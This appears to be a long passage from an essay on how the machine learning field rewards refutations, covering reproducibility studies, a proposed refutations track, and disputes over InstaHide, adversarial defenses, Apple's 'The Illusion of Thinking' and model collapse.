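Raff studied citations to 255 machine learning papers that he had tried to reimplement himself. The papers he managed to reproduce had a higher citation rate, and so did papers whose authors had released their code. Papers with more references per page or more tables also tended to have more citations. Papers whose citations took off and kept accelerating were more common among those he had reproduced.

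This might give an author some encouragement, but the study can't show that careful work causes citations. Strong research groups may both write clearer papers and attract more readers. Raff also chose many of the papers because they interested him, and somebody else might have easily reproduced a paper that he could not.

A more basic limitation is that Raff measured the reward for writing a reproducible paper, not the reward for refuting an unsound one. The field could cite reliable papers generously and still ignore everyone who exposes unreliable ones. Measuring the reward for refuting a paper would require comparing refutations with other papers by similarly placed researchers, published at about the same time in equally prestigious venues. Hill and Stein made a similar comparison for scientists who lost a race to publish.

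Raff's experience suggests one reason why a critic might hesitate. When he first released his data on machine learning papers, he withheld their titles. He had failed to reproduce nearly 100 of the papers, and he feared that readers would conclude that nobody could, which might distress junior authors on the list. Many people emailed him, some heatedly. When he released the data again in 2022, he added a little noise to the citation counts so that readers could not easily identify the papers. He got at least two publications out of his attempts to reproduce papers, but other researchers did not get a list of results to be careful with.

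### Hiring

Neither Raff nor Schaeffer and colleagues studied whether critics get jobs. Prizes and citations are public, but hiring committees seldom explain why they preferred one candidate, and a researcher who has published a refutation has usually published other things. Carlini's career shows that a famous critic can get an excellent job, but it is little evidence of how a doctoral student with one careful refutation and no new method would fare.

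If a hiring committee judges candidates by citation counts and conference names, whatever makes refutations hard to publish will also hurt the critic's job prospects. A laboratory that needs someone to check its experiments might value a refutation highly, even if almost nobody has cited it. How often either happens is unclear, so claims that refuting papers helps or harms a career in machine learning rest mostly on individual cases.

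### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, perhaps beginning with a pilot. Each track would be a separate stream of submissions with its own rules and reviewers. NeurIPS published their paper in its 2025 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting a new method.

Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal has a precedent in the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021. Researchers could already submit such work to the main track, but NeurIPS said that they had too little incentive to do so and that the usual reviewing criteria did not always fit. Schaeffer and colleagues say the same of refutations. Reviewers might need to check, for example, whether the original authors know about the objections and have had a fair chance to answer. They might also have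 to give up anonymous review, because critics often use public exchanges with the original authors as evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues also want the conference to link each accepted refutation to the paper it criticises, so that readers of the original will see it.

Schaeffer and colleagues rejected the name "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. They cite a *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS Spotlights that claimed that patterns of activity found in mammals' brains arise naturally in networks trained to keep track of their own position. Schaeffer and others later argued that the patterns arose because the researchers had subtly built them in. Someone who only reran the original experiments would have seen the patterns again and reported a successful reproduction.

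Reviewers for the new track would apply four criteria:

- **Rigor.** The critic must provide evidence that reviewers can check for themselves, such as a proof or a new analysis of the data.
- **Substance.** The critique must concern a central claim, method or assumption of the original paper. Reviewers should reject submissions that only quibble over details or over who deserves credit.
- **Constructiveness.** The critic should aim to improve the scientific record, keep a professional tone and leave the authors' characters out of it.
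- **Significance.** Reviewers should weigh how influential the original paper was and how much the critique changes the field's understanding.

These criteria would sometimes be hard to apply. Francesco Orabona, who co-wrote the proposal, had criticized a paper on setting an optimizer's step size automatically that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2023. He said that its main contribution was eight years old and that stronger guarantees for similar algorithms already existed. Reviewers might treat this as a substantive objection to the paper's claim of novelty, or as a dispute about credit that the track should reject. The significance criterion also favors critics of famous papers, so mistakes in obscure papers may go uncorrected.

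Schaeffer and some colleagues released a sample submission about a paper that ICLR had selected for an oral presentation in 2025. They concluded from the paper's evidence and further experiments with its code that its central claim lacked support.

The proposal anticipates the objection that the main tracks already publish important refutations and even give them prizes, as they did with Agarwal's. It replies that a science also needs a regular, moderated discussion of ordinary mistakes. The optimizer correction is a good example of what the main tracks miss. But it might not have done well in the new track either, unless the reviewers considered the optimizer influential enough.

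Others may worry that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, or that rivals would organise campaigns against highly cited authors. To guard against this, Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on the four criteria and give the original authors a right of reply. Reviewers would still have to read the bad submissions before rejecting them, and there are already too few qualified reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues cite that shortage as one reason not to try to fix ordinary peer review, but it also counts somewhat against their own plan.

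Refutations can also be wrong. The proposal mentions critics who had to revise their claims about a defense after finding errors in their own experiments. It suggests catching such errors through several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers, with the original authors taking part in some special role. Those authors know the work best, but they also have the strongest motive to resist the criticism. The proposal also objects to reviewers with ties to the criticised work, so a conference would have to let the original authors give evidence but not decide the outcome.

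Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues want the track to be as prestigious as the rest of the conference. A conference can publish refutations in its proceedings and include them in its program, but it can't make hiring committees treat them like other papers.

### What NeurIPS adopted in 2026

In 2026 NeurIPS opened a track for reproducibility papers, which partly overlap with refutations. It created the track by incorporating the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which the computer scientist Joelle Pineau had started at ICLR 2018. In early editions participants chose a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. Many were students, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around the challenge.

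The organisers had long thought that reproducibility studies brought researchers too little recognition. In NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, they write that such studies are "not easily rewarded by the ML community's standard metric of novelty", because they introduce no new architecture or dataset and set no records. To improve this, the organisers first published the papers in *ReScience*, an open journal for reproducibility work, then moved to the better-known TMLR in 2023 and held their own conference at Princeton in 2025, with invited speakers. They describe the NeurIPS track as the next step, and don't mention the proposal for a refutations track.

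The journal TMLR must first accept the paper and certify it as a reproducibility study. The MLRC committee then checks that it suits the program and assigns it a talk or a poster. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment and excludes the papers from the NeurIPS proceedings. Authors may present them at the conference in December 2026, but only in Sydney, one of its three locations.

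The track and the proposal differ in several ways:

| | Proposed refutations track | NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Is a published claim misleading, wrong or unsupported? | Can others obtain a published result, and does it hold in new settings? |
| Confirmations | Not the purpose | Welcome on equal terms with failures |
| Misleading account of a reproducible result | Welcome | Only if reproducibility is the central focus |
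| Age of the criticised paper | No limit proposed | Published in 2025 or later |
| Who reviews | The conference, under special criteria | TMLR, followed by a light check for fit |
| Link from the original paper | Yes | None announced |

Unlike the proposal, the new track rewards replications that confirm a result. A researcher who spends months confirming a result gets almost no credit under the priority rule, but can now present that work at one of the largest conferences in the field. Critics who can't know in advance whether a claim is false also take less risk, because they can publish either way. NeurIPS says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

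It offers less for refutations. The date limit would exclude most of the mistakes that Schaeffer and colleagues complain about, including the Doc2Vec results from 2014 and the privacy paper from 2022. A study like Agarwal's, whose targets were six years old, would also have trouble qualifying. The critique of emergent abilities might not have qualified even when its targets were new, because its authors mainly disputed what the scores meant.

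A reproducibility certificate can also go to researchers who are testing an approach they support. In May 2026, TMLR (2026) gave one to a paper by Basile Terver, Yann LeCun and others on what makes a certain kind of predictive model succeed at physical planning. LeCun is the best-known advocate of that kind of model. Thorough tests by supporters are useful, but rewarding them is different from rewarding an outsider for showing that the model doesn't work.

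MLRC papers had already appeared at NeurIPS as posters in 2022 and 2023, through a scheme for journal articles. They now have an official track of their own, which may impress a hiring committee more than a poster in a general scheme would. But a committee that counts only papers in the NeurIPS proceedings will still not count them.

Some other organisers offer smaller rewards. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to use coding agents to try to reproduce that year's ICML papers over about two and a half weeks in July and August. Participants could earn a place on a leaderboard, and the organisers promised $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 who signed up and asked for it.

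NeurIPS was due to tell authors on October 7, 2026, whether their reproducibility papers had been accepted, but it is unclear how many were. The 88 papers that NeurIPS (2026) announced on October 15 are in the separate Journal Track, which takes articles on any subject from three journals. Of these, 64 came from TMLR, but authors may not present the same paper in both tracks, so none of those 64 count towards the reproducibility total.

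## Do refuted claims lose their standing, and are the refutations right?

A refutation helps the field only if it is right and other researchers act on it. But critics make mistakes, and researchers can go on using a method after someone has shown that it fails.

### A prize for a broken method

InstaHide shows how little a successful attack can change. Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton presented this privacy method at ICML in July 2020. They wanted to let hospitals, for example, train a model on pooled scans without showing each other the scans. To encode a private image, the user blends it with another private image and several public ones in random proportions, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. The values run from −1 to 1, so a flip turns 0.4 into −0.4. The result looks like static, but a network can still learn from it.

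The inventors expected that an attacker would have to work out which public images went into each blend. They conjectured that this would take about *N* to the power *k* − 2 steps, where *N* is the number of public images and *k* is the number of images in a blend. For ten million public images and blends of six, that is 10 to the power 28 steps.

Carlini and eight colleagues found a way around this search. InstaHide users encode each private image many times during training, blending it with different images each time. The critics trained a network to recognise which blends shared a private image, then looked for the image that best fit all the blends in the group. Carlini (2020) also pointed out in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* that the random sign flips destroy only the sign of each pixel value. The inventors could have published the absolute values instead,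 but then anyone could have recognised the subject of an encoded image, such as a cat.

The paper had not defined privacy, but Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) later gave critics a specific test. They published 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images and challenged outsiders to recover the originals. Carlini says his team did so the following week. The challenge's leaderboard scores each attack by how closely its pictures resemble the originals, with 1 for a perfect copy. One attack scored 0.98 by exploiting a predictable random number generator, which the inventors fairly described as a bug in the challenge, not a flaw in the method. But two versions of the general attack scored 0.79 and 0.90. They took about twelve hours on a graphics processor, which Carlini priced at under $20.

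Carlini's team sent the inventors a draft on November 3. About a week later, the inventors replied in a blog post that they had not designed InstaHide to be as strong as RSA, a standard encryption method, and that the attack was not yet cost-effective. They also argued that it would fail where an outsider sees only one encoding of each image, or sees only the model updates computed from the encodings. These limits are real, since the critics needed many encodings of the same image. But the inventors had not stated them beforehand, and without a definition of privacy they could narrow their claim after any attack. Their theorem did not help either, because it showed that some images would be hard to recover, not that ordinary photographs would be.

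In early December, Bell Labs gave InstaHide second place and $50,000. Carlini first complained that the inventors had not withdrawn their entry. Two days later he added a correction, because the inventors had told him that the committee knew about the attack and made the award anyway. According to Carlini, the Bell Labs researcher who presented the award said he did not understand how InstaHide was secure, but that "it works nonetheless".

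The university announced the prize on December 22. *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* (Schultz, 2020) quoted Arora calling InstaHide "probably a first-cut solution" and Song saying that security depends on how quickly one can break a system. A reader would have learned that the protection was uncertain, but not that somebody had already solved the inventors' own challenge. The committee may have meant to reward a promising idea, since the competition was for "disruptive innovations", but most people who hear that a privacy method won a prize will assume that it keeps data private.

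### Retractions and later citations

InstaHide's inventors answered their critics and listed the successful attacks, but inventors of broken defenses seldom correct their original papers. An informal tally attributed to Tramèr has roughly forty publicly broken defenses, one retraction and one amendment. Machine learning conferences rarely give outsiders a way to attach a correction, so one would expect few corrections even if most inventors privately accept that their defense failed. Nearly all of those Tramèr's team contacted in 2020 did accept this.

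Citation counts can show whether later authors stop citing a paper after a failed replication. Paul von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Compared with articles that replicated, those that failed lost only 5% to 9% of their citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Citations made to criticise the originals can't explain much of this, because fewer than 3% of the papers citing the originals also cited the replication attempt.

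Psychologists may have had better reason to ignore a failed replication than machine learning researchers have to ignore a successful attack. A failed replication leaves doubt about who made the mistake, whereas anybody can rerun an attack. No comparable study of broken defenses seems to exist. Papers kept citing defensive distillation after 2016, but many presumably cited it as a defense that had failed.

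Researchers also return to ideas after critics have refuted one version of them, and sometimes they are right to. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, observe that the defense they attacked mostly combines older ideas that did not work, such as random changes to the input. But they also point out that training on adversarial examples, which is still one of the few defenses to have held up, came from revisiting an idea that researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed.

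### A refutation with a bug in it

Zhang and colleagues had good reason to be cautious, because the first version of their refutation was wrong in an important respect. The defense, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and combines the predictions from several layers of a network. It also had a property that usually indicates real robustness. When they let an attack change a blank image without limit until the model classified it as a cat, the result actually looked like a cat.

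Four critics announced that they had broken the defense. Their attack ran in stages and was supposed to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value, but their program measured the distance from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. A pixel could therefore be off by 16/255 after two stages and by 80/255, almost a third of the full range, after ten. The inventors had never claimed that their defense would withstand changes that large.

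In their acknowledgments, the critics credit Fort, whose defense they had attacked, with finding the bug, although Schaeffer and colleagues give the case as an example of critics discovering errors in their own experiments. Fort had the strongest motive to look for a bug, and he knew the defense well enough to find it.

The four corrected their attack and joined three researchers who had been testing the same defense independently. On two standard image collections, the inventors' code had given 62% and 48% accuracy under attack. The corrected attacks reduced this to 11% and 14%. These figures come from only 100 test images, but the critics averaged ten runs, and two attacks with different search procedures gave similar results. The inventors' claim was still badly overstated, even though the first proof of this was invalid.

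The inventors' evaluation also had a fault that an existing test would have exposed. The tester modifies a model so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack the inventors relied on found the example only 60% of the time, so its failure to find adversarial examples against a defense could not show that there were none.

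### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Claims about whether a model can reason are less exact than claims about a defense, which come with a number that critics can test. In June 2025, they produced a much more confused dispute. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

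On each puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, though they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving ability for planning tasks.

People online soon stated the conclusion more strongly. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes a software founder who said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all".

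Within days, Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, published an equally sweeping reply. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. Lawsen wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Opus deserved to be first author but that the preprint site's rules forbade it. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) called the reply a detailed rebuttal.

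The reply's strongest point was about a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle can be solved if and only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the number of people the boat holds. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on puzzles with a boat for three and six or more pairs, and marked them down for not solving these impossible puzzles.

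But Lawsen claimed more than this justified. He wrote that the models had scored zero for correctly recognising unsolvable puzzles, and gave no example of a model recognising one. He also reported that models did very well on fifteen disks when he asked for a short program that would print the moves, but admitted that he had run too few trials for a statistical sample. Programs for this puzzle are also easy to find, so a model that writes one may be copying it from its training data.

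His explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results had a worse problem. A model can write only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The limit in the Apple experiments was about 64,000, and a move takes about ten. In the first version, Lawsen assumed that models had to rewrite the whole list of moves so far at every step. That would take about 5*M*² tokens for *M* moves, so the models would reach the limit at around seven disks, close to where many of them had failed.

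Readers pointed out that the models did not do this. If a model writes each move once, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and still fit within the limit. Eight disks take about 2,550, or 4% of the limit, so the corrected arithmetic does not explain the collapse at around eight disks. Many readers blamed Claude for the mistake, but Lawsen says that a person who read the draft suggested it, and that Claude's original passage assumed each move would appear only once.

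In his second version, Lawsen argued instead that models stop early by choice, and quoted one model's output that gave avoiding a long answer as the reason. Shojaee and colleagues replied in an appendix to their revised paper that, with eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255. If the models had only stopped early, their lists of moves would have been incomplete but correct up to that point.

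They also repeated the test on one model without the usual randomness in choosing each word, and it still collapsed. In response to critics who suggested that the Tower of Hanoi was a special case, they supplied the algorithm for a second puzzle, which again made no difference. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They explained that these crossings need a larger boat, which alters the nature of the puzzle, and so indirectly admitted that the original versions had no solution. But the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, where a solution takes eleven moves, so the main finding survived.

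People disagree about how to interpret the result. The Decoder reported a more careful critique by Lawrence Chan of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Chan argued that a model which writes less when faced with thousands of error-prone moves may be showing good judgment, and that people should care what a model can do with a code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues answered that allowing tools would reveal nothing about whether a model can carry out the steps itself, which is a different ability from the one Chan was asking about. They tested early 2025 models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their results cannot settle what later models can do.

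Lawsen then revealed that he had meant the reply as a joke. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) reports that he realised his mistake when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see serious submissions of about the same quality. Gary Marcus has criticised neural networks since the 1990s and was eager to defend the Apple paper, but he was right to complain, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, that people were still passing the reply around as if it were convincing. In November, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shin, 2025), a journal club's discussion of the Apple paper, presented the reply as work by Anthropic researchers. A colleague at Anthropic noticed the error, and Shin added a correction six days after publication.

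### When both sides are right

The dispute over model collapse, the predicted decline of generative models trained on earlier models' output, is different because critics objected to an assumption and found no mistake in the original result. The result assumed that each model would learn only from the one before, which critics compared to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on GPT-4's output.

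A simple example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a "model" is an estimate of people's average height. The first estimate comes from 100 real measurements, and its squared error is *e* on average. The model then generates 100 artificial measurements around its own estimate, and the next model averages those. If each model uses only the latest batch, every round adds another *e*, so the expected squared error is 100*e* after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit.

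Now suppose each model averages all the batches so far, including the real one. The second batch makes up half the data, so its random error moves the estimate only half as far and adds *e*/4 to the expected squared error. The third adds *e*/9, and so on. The total is *e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds *e* × π²/6, or about 1.64*e*. Two of the critics, Apratim Dey and David Donoho, put π²/6 in the title of a 2024 paper on how to avoid collapse.

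Both calculations are correct, so nobody has refuted the claim that models degrade when each model's training data replaces its predecessor's. The critics refuted at most the prediction that future models will degrade quickly, and only if developers keep their old data. That seems reasonable to expect, but it is an assumption about what companies will do. Saying that the critics "debunked" model collapse is as much an exaggeration as saying that AI is doomed to degrade by training on its own output.

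### Why overstated refutations do well, and what restrains them

Critics have the same incentives as the people they criticise. Like the scientists Romero complained about, they can get credit before anyone knows whether their finding holds up. Readers decide within hours whether to share a refutation, and few rerun an experiment or check the algebra first. "This defense is broken" spreads more easily than "this defense is 14% accurate under attack, not 48%". A critic who spends a month checking a refutation may also lose the credit to someone who publishes first.

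Many readers also want a particular answer. Some enthusiasts for language models were glad to hear that the Apple experiments were worthless, as some sceptics had been to hear that the models could not reason. Neither group had much reason to look for mistakes in a paper that supported their view. The person who corrects a refutation usually gets less credit than the critic did, because most readers have lost interest by then. Meanwhile, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, an unchecked accusation can damage the reputation of researchers whose work was sound.

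Criticised authors are the obvious people to check a refutation, since they know the work and want to find a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues consulted the authors they criticised before submitting their 2020 paper. Carlini's team gave InstaHide's inventors about a month's notice before the prize, enough time to tell the committee. Waiting for authors to agree would be a mistake, though, because they could then block a refutation by not replying. InstaHide's inventors left two of the critics' inquiries unanswered in November.

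Sharing code helps because some errors are nearly impossible to see in a table of results. After their own mistake, Zhang and colleagues also recommended using one program to save the altered images and a separate program to test them against the original defense and the original limit. If the attack has miscalculated the limit, the second program will detect the error.

A published reply forces authors to say which objections they accept. Shojaee and colleagues' appendix is useful even where it is evasive, because readers can compare it with the experiments that were dropped. Later readers will benefit only if they can find the whole exchange from either paper. A formal refutations track could provide those links, but authors can also record errors in their own papers. Zhang and colleagues describe their bug on the first page of the corrected version, and Lawsen kept his faulty calculation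 in an appendix with an explanation. Readers of the Princeton announcement of InstaHide's prize still have to find the attack on their own.

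## Why do public critics pick visible, easy or surprising targets?

Researchers and companies publish far more claims than critics can check, so critics have to choose which ones to spend time on, a step called target selection. Pittelkow, Field and colleagues (2023) report in *The process of replication target selection in psychology* that researchers try to replicate only about 1% of published psychology studies. Two of the team wanted to replicate brain-scanning experiments in social neuroscience and found over 2,000 candidates from the previous ten years. The team describes the usual way of choosing targets as haphazard and often poorly motivated.

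Critics in machine learning also choose their own targets, and their choices may be fairly predictable. If they are rewarded with credit, they should prefer claims that are easy to refute, that are well known, or that would surprise readers if confirmed.

### An illustration of the critic's choice

Suppose a critic expects to gain

*U* = *pV* − *c* − *r*

from working on a claim. Here *p* is the chance of a publishable refutation, *V* is the credit for it, *c* is the cost in time and computing, and *r* is the retaliation the critic expects, such as losing access to a company's models. A failed attempt earns nothing. The table applies the formula to three targets, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, and adds a guess at what each refutation would be worth to society.

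| Target | *p* | *V* | *c* | *r* | Critic's expected payoff | Social value of a refutation | Expected social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular academic defense with public code | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| A famous company's surprising claim | 0.3 | 30 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| A little-read argument in a system card that people rely on | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2.8 | 100 | 30 |

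A critic with these payoffs would attack the academic defense first and leave the system card alone, but society would gain most from the reverse order. This holds even after subtracting the critic's costs from the social value, which leaves 2 for the academic defense, 6 for the remaining target and 26 for the system card.

Only the 0.8 in the first row has much evidence behind it. It is close to the result of Athalye and colleagues, who broke seven of nine defenses in 2018, one of them only partially. The 0.3 for the system card is low in large part because an error in its argument would be hard to prove and the proof hard to publish, so it doesn't mean the argument is probably sound. If half of such arguments are false, a critic can prove the error in three out of four of those cases, and reviewers accept four out of five proofs, then *p* is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.3.

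The two rankings differ because credit does not follow social value. If a refutation always earned the critic half its social value, the system card would come first with a payoff of 11, and the other two targets would have payoffs of 0. Smaller changes would leave the system card's payoff far below the academic defense's 6. It would be −1.8 without any retaliation, 0.2 if checking required no resources, and exactly 0 if a careful but unsuccessful attempt earned as much credit as a refutation.

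Critics also get less credit as they repeat similar refutations, as has happened with attacks on image defenses. If the credit for refuting the academic defense dropped from 10 to 5, the payoff would drop to 2, and the company's claim would become the better target. Critics would then move to another fashionable subject, and the argument in the system card would be no more attractive a target than before.

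### Easy targets

An experienced critic can refute a published claim in an afternoon. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020) recorded his screen from the moment he first opened the code of a defense meant to detect adversarial examples. The defense was due to appear two months later at CCS, a leading security conference. One can score such a detector by the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary picture. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

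Carlini spent the first 44 minutes setting up and reproducing the inventors' reported results with a standard attack. After 72 minutes he had the score down to 0.40, worse than guessing. When he stopped, after 142 minutes, it was 0.017, so the detector nearly always rated the ordinary picture as more suspicious than the attacked one. He concluded that people "vastly over-estimate the difficulty of breaking published defenses" and that the work is often mechanical.

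A newcomer would need much longer than somebody who has done this for years. The recording also leaves out the short paper Carlini wrote about the attack. Still, an expert could plausibly do the work in a few days, and Carlini had good reason to expect success. A year earlier, he had told a security conference that most proposed defenses "are quickly broken".

This shows that the target was easy to attack, but he may have chosen it for other reasons. His private notes are better evidence of how he chooses. *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (Carlini, 2024) reproduces nearly four years of them, with his later comments. Several entries, including one that lists seven candidates, name defenses from recent conferences that he wanted to attack. Most of these entries led to papers. Other entries name well-known products, including an Adobe detector for altered photographs, Apple's photo clustering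 and a filter for spam comments on Wikipedia. None of these ideas became a paper in the form he had noted, though the Adobe idea led to one about other detectors. He is no longer sure why he wanted to attack Apple's product, and he never found time for the comment filter.

That resembles the table, where the academic defense comes out ahead of the famous company. But the notes cover only one critic, who says that when he needs a project, he skims his file of ideas and picks whichever seems most interesting, exciting or important. He doesn't explain his choices by the effort involved. He has pursued about one idea in five.

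Credit has influenced him at least once. He had an idea for a new kind of network but never tried it because he was "tired of breaking all my ideas and having nothing to show for it". Breaking another group's defense takes the same skill, but he can publish the result.

Critics can also choose targets based on what the field needs. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, picked thirteen defenses that illustrated different ideas. But all thirteen came from large conferences, where critics had good reason to expect success and readers were already interested.

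A survey of psychologists provides broader evidence. Pittelkow and colleagues wrote to 682 psychologists who had recently carried out or registered a replication, and 121 completed their survey. In open answers about how they had chosen their targets, 76 of the 121 mentioned feasibility. One said the study had to be one they "could actually conduct given time and resources". The psychologists also rated considerations from 1 (not important at all) to 9 (very important), and they gave a median rating of 7 to whether an ordinary laboratory could repeat the study without special equipment.

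Those figures probably understate how much difficulty puts people off, because the survey would not have reached anyone who considered an expensive replication but gave up before registering it. The psychologists were replicating experiments, which usually requires recruiting participants, whereas a critic of a machine learning paper can often start by downloading the materials.

Authors who share their materials are easier to criticise. The inventors of the CCS defense had given Carlini their code. If they had refused, he would have had to rebuild the defense, and might have attacked a different one. Some of the psychologists treated a refusal to share data or materials as grounds for suspicion, which gives authors a reason to be open. But suspicion alone is rarely enough for a publishable refutation, so an author with a weak claim may still be safer releasing nothing.

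### Visible targets

In June 2023, fifteen researchers, including several professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023). They had collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of the courses that MIT requires for its degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, with suitable prompting, correctly answered every question in a test set that excluded questions based on images, a claim that was bound to attract attention. GPT-4 also graded the answers.

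The paper appeared on June 15. Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, saw it the next morning because it was spreading on Twitter. They write in *What follows is a critical analysis* that they doubted the method within an hour and the data within two. Chowdhuri announced their objections on June 17 in a post that the technology site Wccftech reproduces. The students wrote that much of the test data was contaminated, so GPT-4 could cheat like a student given the answers just before an exam.

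The students then began to repeat the tests and grade the answers by hand, with help from experts who had read their post and volunteered. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% were wrong. The rest were either mostly correct or answered invalid questions. The students called these results preliminary. They had also used the simplest form of the test, which gives the model no worked examples, while the perfect score depended on more elaborate prompting, so the 58% does not directly contradict the 100%. The contamination weakens the claim more, because a perfect score means little if the model had access to the answers.

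One of the fifteen authors, Iddo Drori, withdrew the paper on June 24, nine days after posting it. In his withdrawal note, he cited a lack of permission to release the data and didn't mention the criticism. Someone who found only the withdrawn paper would not learn that its method was in doubt.

The students were well rewarded for a few days' work. iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* summarises an article about them in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* on July 7, three weeks after they first saw the paper. They could hardly have got such coverage by finding the same mistake in a paper that nobody had shared.

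The case can't show that visibility alone attracted the students, because the claim was also surprising and easy to check. The researchers had released some of their data, and the students knew the courses. But the students say they found the paper because it was popular. Critics have to know that a claim exists before they can weigh the credit for refuting it, and the formula above leaves out this effect of visibility.

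Suppose, as another invented example, that one reader in a thousand is able and willing to check a claim. If 500 people read it, the chance that at least one will check it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If 100,000 people read it, a check is practically certain. The readers of an obscure technical document may well be more expert than people on social media, which would narrow the gap, but they would have to be far more expert to close it.

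Psychologists seem to give visibility some weight but are reluctant to call it important. In Pittelkow's survey, 61 of the 121 psychologists mentioned the original study's impact as a motive. Twenty of them judged impact by citations and ten by the journal the study appeared in. Only eight said they were motivated by the study's practical importance outside research. But when they rated considerations on the scale, practical and policy implications got a median of 7 and citation counts only 4.

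The respondents may have given the ratings they thought they should give, or may not have thought about practical importance until they saw it in the survey. Either way, practical importance seems to have influenced their choices less than one would expect from their ratings. Finding out whether anyone has acted on a study takes more work than looking up its citation count.

### Surprising targets

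Critics have a good reason to pick surprising claims, because these are more likely to be false. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If half the effects that scientists test for are real, about 6% of the positive reports will be false, but if only one in twenty is real, about 54% will be false. The experiments are equally good in both cases, but a critic will find far more errors by checking positive reports of improbable effects.

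Some psychologists pick targets partly because the findings are surprising. Doubt about the original finding motivated 62 survey respondents, and 17 of them doubted it partly because it was surprising. One wrote, "in general, I look for papers that I don't believe the findings". Whether a finding was unexpected got a median rating of 6 out of 9.

Pittelkow and colleagues also asked a separate panel, initially 27 people who knew about replication or research methods, what should matter when choosing a target. The panel agreed to consider the strength of the published evidence and flaws in the original design, but to exclude the critic's belief about whether the claim was true and any expectation about whether it would replicate. Many of the psychologists in the survey had chosen targets partly for a reason the panel excluded.

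The panel seems too strict if the purpose is to find errors. A critic with limited time should look where errors are likely, and an expert's disbelief in a study is some evidence that it contains one. Choosing targets this way becomes a problem when people use the results to judge a whole field. If critics check only the studies they already doubt, the share that fails will be higher than in the field as a whole.

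Surprising results are also easier for a critic to publish. The economists Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Mauricio Romero surveyed the editors of leading economics journals and found them much more willing to publish a replication that overturned the original result than one that confirmed it, a preference called overturn bias. Someone who replicates a doubtful claim therefore has a fair chance of publishing, but someone who replicates a claim that everybody believes will usually confirm it and then have trouble finding a journal.

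Overturn bias may affect the analysis as well as the choice of target. An economist who repeats a study usually has to make many small decisions, such as which observations to exclude. If only a failure to replicate is publishable, he has a motive to make the decisions that produce one. A machine learning critic has less freedom to do this when testing a defense whose claim specifies a number and a threat model than when testing a claim that a model can or can't reason.

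The preference is a matter of editorial policy, so changing that policy can attract critics to different targets. Three psychologists among the survey's 121 respondents said they had replicated studies from certain journals because those journals had become willing to publish replications. That is a small number, but few journals had made such an offer.

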